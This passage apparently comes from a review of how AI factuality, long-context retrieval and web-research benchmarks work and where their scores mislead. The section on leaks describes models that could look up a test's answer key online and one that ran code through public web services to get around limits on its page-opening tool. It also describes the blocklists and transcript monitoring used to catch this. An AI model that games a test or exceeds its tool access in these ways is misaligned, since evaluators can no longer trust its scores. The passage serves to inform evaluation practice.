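| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average across the whole suite, 68.8%, although it scored above 70% on both short-question tests. The average also includes a test of grounding in supplied documents and a test with images. No model reached 50% on the image test. Developers have released stronger models since then.

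Models differ much less when they can search. Scores ranged from 15.8% to 76.4% on the closed-book questions and from 60.0% to 83.8% on the search questions. The ranking also changed, with Gemini 2.5 Pro placing second of the 15 models on the closed-book questions and thirteenth on the search questions. A closed-book score is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will do in AI search.

A model's two scores come from different questions, so the gap between them does not measure the benefit of search. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores are almost equal, but search may still have helped it. The search questions are designed to be difficult even with web access, and the model might have got very few of them right from memory.

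To measure how much search helps, a model must answer the same questions with search on and off, as in Kale's test. In that test, search cut the share of questions not answered correctly by about three-fifths for both GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku, the weaker model, gained more in percentage points, and the gap in accuracy between the two models shrank from 34 points to 16.

Accuracy can rise even when a model gives more false answers. Suppose a model without search gets 60 of 100 questions right and 15 wrong, and abstains on 25. With search, it gets 80 right and 17 wrong, and abstains on 3. Its accuracy rises by 20 points, but it also gives two more false answers. This risk is real, because the models that Xie and colleagues tested abstained less often on unanswerable questions when they could search. A comparison with and without search should therefore report wrong answers and abstentions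 separately.

The FACTS scores do not separate false answers from abstentions. Google DeepMind announced that the "error rate" on FACTS Search fell by 55% from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro. This figure matches the fall from 36.1% to 16.2% in the share of replies that were not correct. That share includes any abstentions, so the figure does not show how many fewer false statements the newer model made. Abstention may partly explain the low closed-book score of Claude 4.5 Opus, since Anthropic's models have tended to abstain more often than their rivals.

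### Long answers, everyday questions and sources

Wei and colleagues leave open whether a model that gives accurate short answers also writes accurate long ones. The error rate on short questions cannot be applied directly to long answers. Of Fable 5.2's replies marked right or wrong on AA-Omniscience, about 13% were wrong. At that rate per claim, about 75% of ten-claim answers would contain an error if the errors were independent. But a model writing a long answer can leave out details it does not know, whereas a test question requires one particular detail. Writing at length also adds risks, such as drawing a false conclusion from two correct facts.

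The questions are not typical of what people ask, either. SimpleQA discarded any question that all four models answered correctly. Cheng and colleagues started from topics that interested many users, but then chose the least common of these and kept only questions that several open models found difficult. Error rates on such sets are probably higher than on simple everyday questions. They are less informative about practical questions like the one about the childcare subsidy, where the model has to apply a rule to someone's circumstances.

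SimpleQA also excludes questions whose answers change over time, which are the ones people most need search for. Kale found that models often failed on such questions even with search. Every SimpleQA question has an answer, so the test can show whether a model abstains when it does not know something, but not whether it recognises a question that has no answer or rests on a false assumption.

Published questions can also end up in training data, which would raise a model's score without making it more reliable on other questions. FACTS and AA-Omniscience keep some of their questions private for this reason. When version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience came out, Artificial Analysis compared the scores of 86 models on its public and private questions and found an average difference of only 0.2 points. Because the public questions were new, this mainly shows that the two sets were equally difficult. If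 models later do much better on the public set, they were probably trained on its questions.

Finally, a correct short answer does not show where the model got it. The grader compares the reply with the answer key and ignores any citation. If a system with search correctly names Michio Sugeno, it may have found the name on a page, or produced it from training and attached a link afterwards. Annotators found a Wikipedia page to support about 3,500 of SimpleQA's 4,326 answers, so a model may well have seen many of these facts in training. A high score with search is evidence of factuality, but not of grounding or citation support.

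## Finding planted facts in long texts

After an AI search system opens the right pages, it must still find the right facts in them. It can use only what fits in the model's *context window*, the amount of text the model can process at once. Developers measure this in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Several current models have context windows of a million tokens, roughly 750,000 English words, and a deep research agent may fill much of that window during one task.

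Planted-fact tests measure how well a model finds specific information in a long text. In the simplest ones, the tester inserts a sentence into a long document and asks the model a question that only this sentence answers. The tester knows the correct answer and where it is, and can change the length of the text or the position of the sentence while keeping everything else the same.

### The original test

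The developer Greg Kamradt (2023) published the best-known version, *Needle In A Haystack*, in November 2023. The "needle" was a sentence saying that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. The "haystack" was essays by the investor Paul Graham, joined together and cut to the required length. The model had to answer a question using only this text. A forum post that reuses Kamradt's code, *Validating Middle of Context in GPT-4-128K*, gives the question as "What is the most fun thing to do in San Francisco?"

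Kamradt tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 15 text lengths, from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, with the sentence planted at 15 depths, from the top of the document to the bottom, which made 225 combinations. A grader model compared each reply with the planted sentence and scored its accuracy. On the results slide, *LLM Context Length Testing*, most combinations scored 100%, but a few scored 0%. The failures came mainly in texts of more than about 73,000 tokens, when the planted sentence was between 7% and 50% of the way down.

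A model could score low even when it had found the needle. Anthropic raised the score of its Claude 2.1 from 27% to 98% by starting the model's reply with a phrase that introduced the most relevant sentence. Claude 2.1 had apparently found the sentence but tended not to base an answer on one remark unrelated to the rest of the document. Arize's *The Needle In a Haystack Test*, which compares the two prompts, warns that small differences in wording can change the results greatly.

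Scores soon approached the maximum. In early 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro found more than 99% of needles in texts of up to a million tokens. The task is easy because the question repeats much of the needle's wording and nothing else in the essays resembles an answer. A keyword search for "San Francisco" would do nearly as well. The text also always contains the needle, so the test doesn't measure whether a model would invent an answer if there were none.

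### Facts in the middle

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) used a design closer to AI search. They gave models a question and up to 30 Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. The others were search results for the same question. They moved the useful passage to different positions in the list. With 20 passages, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 75.8% of the questions correctly when the useful passage came first, 53.8% when it was tenth and 63.2% when it came last. With no passages, it answered 56.1% correctly, slightly more than when the useful passage was tenth.

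For simple questions, this effect has largely disappeared. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered such questions accurately wherever the fact was, even when the text nearly filled the context window. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) placed facts at 11 positions and found no notable difference between positions across 18 models.

Position still mattered in a different task. Models had to copy a text exactly that repeated one word, such as "apple", up to 10,000 times, with a single "apples" somewhere in it. They were most likely to put the odd word in the right place if it came near the beginning. Equal accuracy at every position in a needle test therefore does not show that a model reads every part of a text equally well for every purpose.

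### Harder things to find

Later tests removed the features that made the original easy. *RULER*, by Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), has 13 tasks. In several of them, the text contains more than one needle and the model has to find them all. In another, the model has to list every variable that equals a given value, such as 12345. One line might set X1 to 12345, a line thousands of words later might set X2 equal to X1, and a third might set X3 equal to X2. A model that misses one of these links also misses the variables that depend on it. GPT-4's average score fell from 96.6% at 4,000 tokens to 81.2% at 128,000. All the models tested had advertised context windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half performed satisfactorily at that length.

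*NoLiMa*, by Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), removes the wording that the question and the needle share. One question is "Which character has been to Helsinki?", and the needle is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. Answering requires the knowledge that Kiasma is in Helsinki. GPT-4o scored 99.3% in short texts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. Hong and colleagues object that 72.4% of the question and needle pairs require outside knowledge, so the test measures two abilities at once. But a lack of knowledge cannot explain the drop, since GPT-4o answered nearly all the questions correctly in short texts. The design matters for AI search because people seldom phrase a question in the words of the page that answers it.

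MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) tests whether a model can tell similar passages apart. The model is given a long conversation in which a user asks for the same thing several times, such as a poem about tapirs, among many other requests. It must then reproduce one particular reply, such as the third poem. A search system faces a similar problem when it has opened both this year's and last year's versions of a fee table.

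In the "8-needle" version of MRCR, the conversation contains eight matching replies, but each question asks for only one. OpenAI's version scores how similar the model's text is to the original. A score of 75% could mean that the model reproduced three-quarters of the poems perfectly and failed completely on the rest, or that it copied all of them imperfectly. It doesn't mean that the model found six facts out of eight.

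GraphWalks, also from OpenAI, fills the text with links between items that have meaningless names. Suppose A links to B and C, which both link to D. One kind of question asks for the items exactly two links away from A, which is D. Another asks for the "parents" of D, the items that link directly to it, which are B and C. No single line contains the whole answer, and the model has to check the entire list to be sure it has missed nothing. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's named items that are correct and the share of all correct items that it named.

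A longer GraphWalks text also contains a larger network to search. Hong and colleagues point out that a lower score at a million tokens may therefore reflect a harder puzzle as well as a longer text.

*Summary of a Haystack*, by Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), comes closest to the work of a deep research agent. Each haystack is a set of about 100 documents, totaling roughly 100,000 tokens, and the researchers repeated particular findings in several of them. The model writes a bulleted summary and cites the documents behind each point. The test scores both whether the summary includes each finding and whether it cites the right documents.

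Suppose a finding appears in six documents, and the summary states it correctly but cites four documents, only three of which contain it. Three-quarters of the citations are correct and half of the six sources are cited, so the citation score (again F1) is 60%. The joint score for that finding is also 60%. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus both had joint scores below 20% when they had to read all the documents. The researchers estimated that a person would score 56%. These models are old now, but few later long-text tests have scored finding facts and citing sources together.

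### Context rot

Hong and colleagues tested whether length alone makes models less accurate. They kept each question and needle the same and changed only the amount of other text, using eight lengths for each combination. They found that accuracy declined as the text got longer, which they call "context rot". Their employer, Chroma, makes a database for retrieving relevant text, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs cause problems.

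One test question was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" Each question was paired with eight needles, some close to its wording and others less so. In short texts, the stronger models did well even with the less similar needles. Accuracy fell as the texts grew longer, and fell faster for those needles. The wording alone cannot explain the drop, since the same models had handled the same pairs in shorter texts.

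They then added *distractors*, sentences that resemble the right evidence but do not answer the question. In the needle, the classmate's best advice was to write every week. The distractors included a professor's advice, the classmate's worst advice, and advice the writer no longer believed in. Even one distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew with the length of the text. Anthropic's models tended to reply that they could not find an answer, while OpenAI's more often gave a confident wrong one.

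The effects of the surrounding text are harder to explain. All 18 models did better when the researchers shuffled the haystack's sentences into random order, although one might expect a needle to stand out more in a coherent essay. Among Graham's essays, needles about information retrieval were easier to find than needles about writing, which were closer to the essays' subject matter. Among scientific papers, however, the choice of needle made little difference. Two kinds of haystack are too few to establish a general rule.

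The most realistic experiment used LongMemEval, a set of questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant. Hong and colleagues gave models 306 questions, once with the whole history (about 113,000 tokens on average) and once with only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). Every model did markedly better with only the relevant parts. One question asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings. Given the full history, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the dates were missing, although the history included them.

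This may help explain why models in the CIVI test sometimes answered wrongly after finding a page that was enough on its own to answer the question. The other search results may have acted as distractors, but the CIVI researchers did not vary the amount of text, so this explanation is untested.

Hong and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, and newer models do much better on related tasks. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what makes long texts difficult than of how often a current model fails.

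### Finding every fact

Many questions need several facts. For example, a comparison of parking charges in eight cities is incomplete if any city's charge is missing. If a model finds each fact with probability *p*, independently of the others, it finds all *n* facts with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. At 95% per fact, it finds 7.6 of the eight charges on average, but it finds all eight only 66% of the time.

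| Chance of finding each fact | All 8 found | All 20 found | All 50 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 66% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 92% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

To find all eight facts 95% of the time, the model would need to find each one about 99.4% of the time. The difference between 95% and 99% on a single-needle test therefore matters a great deal for a long report, though it may look small on a chart.

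The successes are probably not independent, though. A model may do badly on an entire text because the text is confusing or full of distractors. In an extreme case, the model finds all eight facts in 95% of texts and none in the other 5%. The rate for finding all eight is then 95%, the same as the rate for each fact.

The facts may also differ in difficulty. If a model always finds seven of them and finds the eighth 60% of the time, its average rate is again 95%, but it finds all eight only 60% of the time. With an average of 95%, the chance of finding all eight must be between 60% and 95%. The 66% calculated by assuming independence is therefore near the bottom of the range.

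A model's success rate at finding one planted fact may not hold when there are several. In 2024, LangChain, a company that makes tools for building AI applications, planted several facts in a text, and GPT-4 consistently found those near the end and missed those near the beginning. Current models may not have the same weakness. Testers should still report how often a model finds every planted fact, because they cannot reliably calculate this from the average share it finds.

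Repetition on the web makes facts easier to find. If two pages state each fact and the model has an independent 95% chance of finding each statement, it finds a given fact 99.75% of the time and all eight facts about 98% of the time. Pages that copy from one another give the model more chances to find a fact, but no more evidence that it is true.

### Results at up to a million tokens

The highest recent scores are OpenAI's. Its announcement of *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100.0% on the 8-needle version of MRCR with texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% with texts of 512,000 to a million. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% and 73.8%. The software developer Simon Willison suggested that OpenAI may have overcome one of the field's lasting problems. Each figure is the best result across effort settings, and OpenAI notes that its research set-up may give slightly different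 output from ChatGPT.

Google uses its own version of MRCR and usually reports an average over texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports scores of 97.0% for that model, 93.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and 81.5% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Nine months earlier, Gemini 3 Pro had scored 77.0% at that length and 26.3% at a million tokens, according to a leaked Google document that Kellogg (2025) reproduced in *Bluesky Thread*. A high score at 128,000 tokens is therefore weak evidence of good performance at a million. Gemini 3.7 Flash's 97.0% is also not comparable with Astra's 96.3%, which comes from a different version of the test and much longer texts.

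Even scores on the same version of MRCR may not be comparable. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) warns against comparing results from different sources, partly because OpenAI runs its models at a very high reasoning setting. Such settings may matter a lot. In *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91.9% at 256,000 tokens, while its successor, Opus 4.7, scored only 59.2%. Mowshowitz attributes the drop to the older model's very large reasoning allowance, which the newer one did not support. If so, the drop reflects the change in allowance more than a change in how well the models read.

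Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% at a million tokens, compared with 36.6% for GPT-5.4 and 25.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Anthropic figures quoted in AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context*. All three models date from early 2026, and their scores show that a million-token context window did not then guarantee that a model could use it.

For its later models, Anthropic switched to GraphWalks. The June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, from Anthropic, gives these F1 scores:

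| Model | Items at a set distance, 256K tokens | Same, 1M tokens | Parents, 256K tokens | Same, 1M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 | 99.96 | 97.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.7 | 74.3 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 | 99.3 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 | 90.1 | 58.5 |

Finding parents in the shorter texts is almost solved. In four of five runs, Mythos 5 missed one item on one question, and in the fifth it made no mistakes. Following links across a million tokens was still difficult for every model in the table.

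Anthropic changed the test in two ways. Its version gives full marks to an empty reply when the correct answer is an empty list, which the original scoring marked as zero. It also asks for items at exactly the stated distance, while the original wording could include nearer ones. Both changes make sense, but the scores for GPT-5.5 come from OpenAI's announcement, so some of the gap between the companies may be due to the scoring.

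### From retrieval to coding

Anthropic has since dropped GraphWalks as well. The long-context sections of its cards for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and Claude Fable 5.1 (September) contain only ProgramBench, a coding test. Anthropic's comparison of Claude Fable 5.2 with GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon has no test of retrieval from long texts either.

In ProgramBench, an agent gets a finished program and its documentation, and has to write new code that behaves the same way. It has no access to the internet or to tools that would recover the original code. Automated tests compare the two programs' behaviour. On the 166 tasks that Anthropic considered reliable enough to score, Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the tests, Fable 5 passed 86.3% and Opus 5 passed 85.4%.

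Anthropic gives good reasons for the change, arguing that ProgramBench resembles practical work and that Fable 5.1's longest attempts reached the full million tokens. It also objected that MRCR piles up distractors to trick the model, which is not how people use long texts. That objection is weaker for AI search, where similar pages, old versions and near-copies are common.

ProgramBench is a poor measure of how well a model finds facts, because the score combines reading, planning, programming and debugging, and Anthropic does not break it down by length of text. An agent that forgets a detail of the documentation can also run the original program and see what it does. A system writing a report from 100 web pages has no such check, so an overlooked exception in a benefits rule may go unnoticed.

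The change also removes a measure that distinguished between models. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 differed by 14 points on the million-token "parents" task, while all three ProgramBench scores are within 2.2 points of each other. Anthropic may have dropped some of the GraphWalks tasks because results were nearly perfect, but that would not explain dropping the one on which Mythos 5 scored 79.4. Nothing in the cards suggests that Anthropic was hiding a poor result, since Mythos 5 had the highest score on all four tasks. But readers cannot use the Fable 5.1 card to compare that model with GPT-6 Astra at finding facts in long texts.

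### Whether the scores predict cited answers

*HELMET* (2024), the most direct study of this question, tested more than 50 models on seven kinds of long-text task, including retrieving planted facts, answering questions from supplied passages, and writing answers with citations. Scores on simple planted-fact tests did not reliably predict performance on the practical tasks. The practical tasks also correlated only weakly with one another, so a model that was good at answering from passages was not necessarily good at citing them.

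Newer results also suggest that a large gain in finding planted facts can come with only a small gain in web research, although they cover few models and do not measure citations. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the shortfall from a perfect score on the longest MRCR texts fell from 26.2 to 3.7 points, or 86%. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, OpenAI reports a rise from 90.4% to 91.5%, which reduces the shortfall by only 11%. An announcement based on the MRCR figure would exaggerate the model's improvement at web research.

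Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 allows a similar comparison. On DeepSearchQA, in which models compile lists of answers from the web, Mythos 5 scored 94.2%, Mythos Preview 94.4% and Opus 4.8 93.1%, with margins of error of more than a point. Mythos 5 led Opus 4.8 by only 1.1 points on this test, compared with 14 points in finding parents at a million tokens.

One reason is that all these models already do well on the web tests, which leaves little room for improvement. Another is that agents can avoid very long texts. In its BrowseComp runs, Mythos 5 could use up to ten million tokens in total, but the system replaced earlier material with a summary whenever the text reached 200,000 tokens, so the model's ability to read a million tokens at once hardly mattered. The choice of what to keep in the summary may have mattered more, and needle tests do not measure that.

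A high score shows only that the model can find a passage when it is there, but a very low score is still a useful warning for anyone who plans to give a model many documents at once. To measure how length affects cited answers, a tester could extend the LongMemEval experiment to web pages. The model would answer the same questions from the relevant pages alone and then with hundreds of other pages added, and the tester would check every claim and citation in both sets of answers.

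## Finding and combining facts on the web

In planted-fact tests, the model has the text that contains the answer. An AI search system has to find the text first, and may have to combine facts from many pages. The tests in this section give a model a search tool and a question that is hard to answer without one. The answer may be a single name, a complete list or a long report.

### Questions written backwards

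OpenAI's BrowseComp has 1,266 questions with short answers. The question writers started from the answer and worked back to a question. In an invented example, a writer picks a little-known television series, reads about it, and asks, "Which series from the 1970s had exactly 11 episodes, a lead actor who had trained as a dentist, and theme music by a future judge?" Anyone given the title can confirm it by checking four facts, but someone without it may have to go through thousands of series or find a shortcut, such as a list of actors with dental degrees.

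The writer also needs to be confident that only one answer fits. If 5,000 series date from the 1970s and each of the other three clues is true of one in 50, an average of about 0.04 other series would fit all the clues by chance. A second correct answer is unlikely, but the writer can't rule it out without checking every series.

*Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that BrowseComp's developers tested the questions on ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and on an early version of OpenAI's deep research agent, and confirmed that none of them could solve the questions. Early scores were therefore low by design, as with SimpleQA.

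Leading systems now answer about nine in ten questions correctly. CodingFleet's *Claude Fable 5 Complete Review* gives 90.1% for GPT-5.5 Pro, close to GPT-6 Astra's 91.5%. With 1,266 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so these two are too close to rank. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 scores 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as several agents working together. That 5.3-point gain is larger than the 3.5-point gap between Mythos 5 alone and Astra.

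A BrowseComp score measures persistence and skill at finding obscure facts. Few people ask questions like these. The grader checks only the final answer, so a system that verified two of the four clues and guessed the rest would get full marks if it named the right series.

### Separating the search engine from the model

If two systems use different search engines, the gap between their scores may come from the search engine or the model. To separate these two effects, *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaces the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents.

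The researchers first gave OpenAI's o3 each BrowseComp question together with its answer, and had it look for web pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking whether the pages were enough to answer the question, and searched for more where they were not. The researchers kept 830 questions, with an average of 6.1 evidence documents each. They added distractors by splitting each question into simpler ones and collecting the Google results for those.

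Each model then answered the questions with two search tools. BM25 is an older method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. Qwen3-Embedding-8B uses a language model to match documents to the query by meaning.

| Model | Correct with BM25 | Correct with Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |

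The better search tool added 14 to 21 points for these models. The model mattered more, since GPT-5 with the weaker tool beat Opus 4 with the better one. GPT-5 also searched about twice as often, 22 to 23 times per question compared with 10 to 11 for Opus 4.

Each answer also came with the model's confidence estimate. GPT-5's calibration error, a measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 13.5% with BM25 and 9.1% with the better tool. GPT-4.1's was 69.0% and 54.7%. Because GPT-4.1 was right so rarely, most of its error must come from overconfidence, with high confidence estimates on many wrong answers.

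These scores depend on the fixed set-up. To save money, the search tools returned only the first 512 tokens of each document. For 13.5% of the questions, this cut off the answer in every document that contained it. The researchers also had to drop about a third of BrowseComp's questions, mostly because they could not gather complete evidence even when they knew the answer. The remaining questions may be easier than average.

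A collection built around the questions is also much smaller than the web. *CORE* (2026), a paper on search agents, uses two newer variants with larger collections. One has 232 questions and about six million Wikipedia articles. The other searches ClimbMix, a web collection of 400 billion tokens built independently of the test, and uses only the BrowseComp-Plus questions for which ClimbMix has evidence for every step.

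### Complete lists

Many research questions have several answers, and a system has to decide when it has found them all. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) presents 900 tasks from Google, some with a single answer and some with a list. One task is to list every country with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 years and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. A researcher using the system's list to plan a study would never consider a country it missed, and might include one that doesn't qualify.

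As in GraphWalks, the F1 score combines *precision*, the share of the listed items that are correct, and *recall*, the share of all correct items that the system listed. A list is "fully correct" only if it has every right item and no wrong ones. Suppose the task is to list the eight planets of the solar system:

| Submitted list | Precision | Recall | F1 | Fully correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight planets | 100% | 100% | 100% | Yes |
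| Neptune missing | 100% | 87.5% | 93.3% | No |
| All eight, plus Pluto | 88.9% | 100% | 94.1% | No |
| Neptune missing, plus Pluto | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% | No |

One mistake lowers the score more on a shorter list. New Hampshire is the only US state that borders Maine, so a system that answers "New Hampshire and Vermont" has a precision of 50% and an F1 of 66.7%.

In the first published results, Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent had an average F1 of 81.9%, but only 66.1% of its answers were fully correct. Another 10.3% included every right item but also at least one wrong one, 13.7% had some of the right items but not all, and 10.0% had none. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro had almost the same share of fully correct answers, 65.2%, with a margin of error of about three points.

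The two measures can also rank systems differently. GPT-5 got more answers fully correct than Gemini 3 Pro (59.4% vs. 56.6%), but its average F1 was lower (73.2% vs. 76.9%). GPT-5 more often returned no correct items. Someone who needs a finished list would prefer GPT-5, while someone who plans to check and extend the list might do better with Gemini.

Gupta and colleagues describe errors at several stages of the work. When asked which of a group of EU countries transported the least freight, Google's agent found the right candidates but could not find exact figures, so it estimated them and ranked the countries wrongly. GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet of airport punctuality data that seemed to contain the whole answer, but it reported that it could not open the file and stopped. In a third task, it listed the botanists in a library's collection but failed to remove those who had held a particular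 professorship.

If Claude Mythos 5's more recent 94.2% is an average F1, the test's main measure, it does not show how many lists were fully correct. In the extreme case, a system that added one wrong item to every complete eight-item list would score 94.1% without getting any list fully correct.

A similar test, WideSearch, has 200 tasks in English and Chinese whose answers are whole tables. A task counts as solved only if every cell matches the reference table. OpenRouter (2026), a company that sells access to AI models, runs the test with the same model and different search engines. Its best result in August 2026 was an F1 of 84.0% for individual items, from GPT-5.6 Sol with Perplexity's search engine and up to 25 rounds of searching. This measure gives credit for incomplete tables, so the share of tasks fully solved must be lower unless the errors are concentrated in a few tables.

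Nobody knows the full answer for some lists. WANDR, a set of 500 tasks from the AI search company Perplexity, tests systems on such lists without an answer key. One task is to find at least 70 American companies that announced a new chief executive or finance chief in March or April 2026. For each company, the system must supply one page about the appointment and another about its stock market listing, which makes 140 records for 70 companies.

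According to Perplexity's *WANDR*, the software behind the test, the grader opens each submitted page, merges different names for the same company, removes duplicates and judges the records. It checks whether the page supports the record, so a record can pass even if the page is wrong. Recall also means something different here than in DeepSearchQA. If the task requires 70 companies, a system that finds 70 valid ones has full recall, even if 200 companies made such announcements.

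Perplexity tested six systems, and its own came first, with an F1 of 36.3% when incomplete entries earned partial credit and 13.3% when only complete and correct entries counted. Anthropic's system was second, with 24.9% and 7.2%. Perplexity sells AI search, and the grader uses the company's service to open the pages. If that service cannot open a page that a rival found, the rival may lose credit for a valid record.

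### Research reports

A report has no single right answer, so testers mark it against a *rubric*, a list of things that it should or should not contain. Perplexity's DRACO test has 100 tasks based on requests to the company's deep research agent. *DRACO* (2026) reports that the company sampled 1,000 requests from September and October 2025 where the user had disliked an answer. A language model removed personal details and made the requests more specific, and experts reviewed the final 100.

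The rewriting made the requests much more specific. One began as a string of phrases about the size of the industrial automation market, robot adoption and government initiatives. The final version covers Saudi Arabia from 2015 to 2025, names two companies and two building projects, and lists the preferred sources. Graders can mark answers to a precise request more consistently, but the test no longer measures how well a system handles a vague one.

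Twenty-six experts, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, wrote the rubrics with help from a language model. Each task has an average of about 39 criteria. Roughly 20 concern factual accuracy, nine the breadth and depth of the analysis, six the presentation and five the citations. A grader model decides whether the report meets each criterion. Criteria have different weights, and those that describe errors have negative weights, down to −500 for dangerous medical advice. The score is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive weights, with a minimum of zero.

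Suppose a rubric has three positive criteria, worth 20, 10 and 10 points, and a penalty of 25 for a particular false claim. A report that meets the first two but makes the false claim gets 5 points out of 40, or 12.5%. DRACO also gives an unweighted pass rate, which would be 50% here because the report passes two of the four criteria.

These are the weighted scores for four of the seven systems in the paper:

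| System | Factual accuracy | Breadth and depth | Presentation | Citation quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research (with Claude Opus 4.6) | 67.9% | 66.0% | 90.3% | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search | 57.9% | 57.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 54.9% | 59.9% | 87.1% | 51.5% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 51.4% | 51.4% | 63.2% | 45.8% |

*DRACO* concludes that the systems did worst on factual accuracy or citation quality, which is broadly right but depends on the measure. By weighted score, five of the seven systems did worst on citation quality and the other two on breadth and depth. By unweighted pass rate, all seven did worst on factual accuracy. Presentation was the strongest area on both measures, so good presentation is a poor guide to a report's accuracy.

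Nearly all the factual accuracy criteria are facts that a good report should state correctly, so a report can fail them by omitting the facts as well as by getting them wrong. A score of 67.9% therefore doesn't mean that 32.1% of the report's statements were false. A report with only true statements could still score poorly if it left out enough of the required facts, and false statements that the rubric doesn't cover don't lower the score.

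Perplexity's product came first in all four categories and all ten subject areas. Some of the design put it at a disadvantage, since the requests came from its own dissatisfied users and the experts revised any task on which it scored above 90%. But the company also chose the tasks, the rivals and the settings. Its system ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from 2026, while OpenAI's agents dated from June 2025. The fairest comparison is with the same model using Anthropic's standard search tool, which scored 59.8% overall, against 70.5% for Perplexity's system.

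Newer models score higher. Steel.dev's *DRACO* (2026), a table of results last updated in June, lists Claude Mythos 5 first with 86.4%. Anthropic ran that test itself and used one of its own models as the grader. Changing the grader alone can move a score by 10 to 25 points, so this result is not comparable with Perplexity's 70.5%. The table also has no scores by category, so it does not show whether accuracy and citations are still the weakest areas.

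### Leaks and changing pages

Unlike in a closed-book test, a system tested on the live web may find the answer key. People post test questions and answers on data-sharing sites, in research papers and on social media, and a search engine can return those pages. A model might also recognise the unusual style of a BrowseComp question and search for the test by name. In either case, it would get full marks without doing the research.

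Keeping a model from finding a test's answers online can take a lot of work. When Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 with search on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, it blocked about 70 sites and pages known to discuss the exam. The list includes the exam's own website, the data-sharing site Hugging Face and several copies of it, homework-help sites, a *Nature* article and individual posts on X. The list also includes web archives and a translation service, which could show a blocked page under another address.

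Anthropic also restricted the tool that opens pages. In earlier testing, a model with a less restricted tool could run its own code through public web services to reach any address on the internet. The new tool opens only addresses that have already appeared in search results or on pages the model has read. Another model, Claude Opus 5, reviewed every transcript for signs that Fable 5.1 had taken an answer from a source about the exam, and Anthropic re-graded confirmed cases as wrong.

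Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% with tools and 60.9% without. The 4.1-point difference is about 103 questions, so 25 undetected leaks would account for a quarter of it. The tools also included code execution, so search may not explain the whole gain even if nothing leaked. The precautions can only reduce the risk, because a blocklist covers only leaks that someone has already found, and the transcripts don't show whether the model learned an answer in training.

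Leaks also make it harder to compare models over time. A model tested a year after a benchmark's release searches a web with more pages about that benchmark, so part of its improvement over earlier models may come from those pages. A fixed collection such as BrowseComp-Plus avoids this because it excludes anything posted later.

Pages also change or disappear. Gupta and colleagues tied their questions to particular dates or stable sources, but warn that the answer key will still need regular manual checks. Suppose the World Bank revises a country's immunisation rate for 2023 from 84% to 86%. The correct answer to the task about small countries might then include one more country, and a system that used the current figures would lose marks against the old key. Chen and colleagues excluded 137 BrowseComp questions because they could not retrieve every page that o3 had cited. Some of the addresses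 were ones o3 had made up.

### The same request, ten times

A system may write a different report each time it is asked the same question, even if the web has not changed. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) sent the same open-ended question about cybersecurity to Google's deep research agent ten times in April 2026. The reports typically had about 5,300 words, 162 different names of organisations, products, techniques and the like, and links to 79 different web addresses.

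The researchers compared every pair of reports by *Jaccard similarity*, the number of items in both reports divided by the number in either. The median was 0.12 for names and just over 0.01 for cited web addresses. At those medians, two reports of typical length, with 162 names and 79 addresses each, would share about 35 names and one or two addresses. When a match required both the same name and the same source, the median pair had four matches out of 678.

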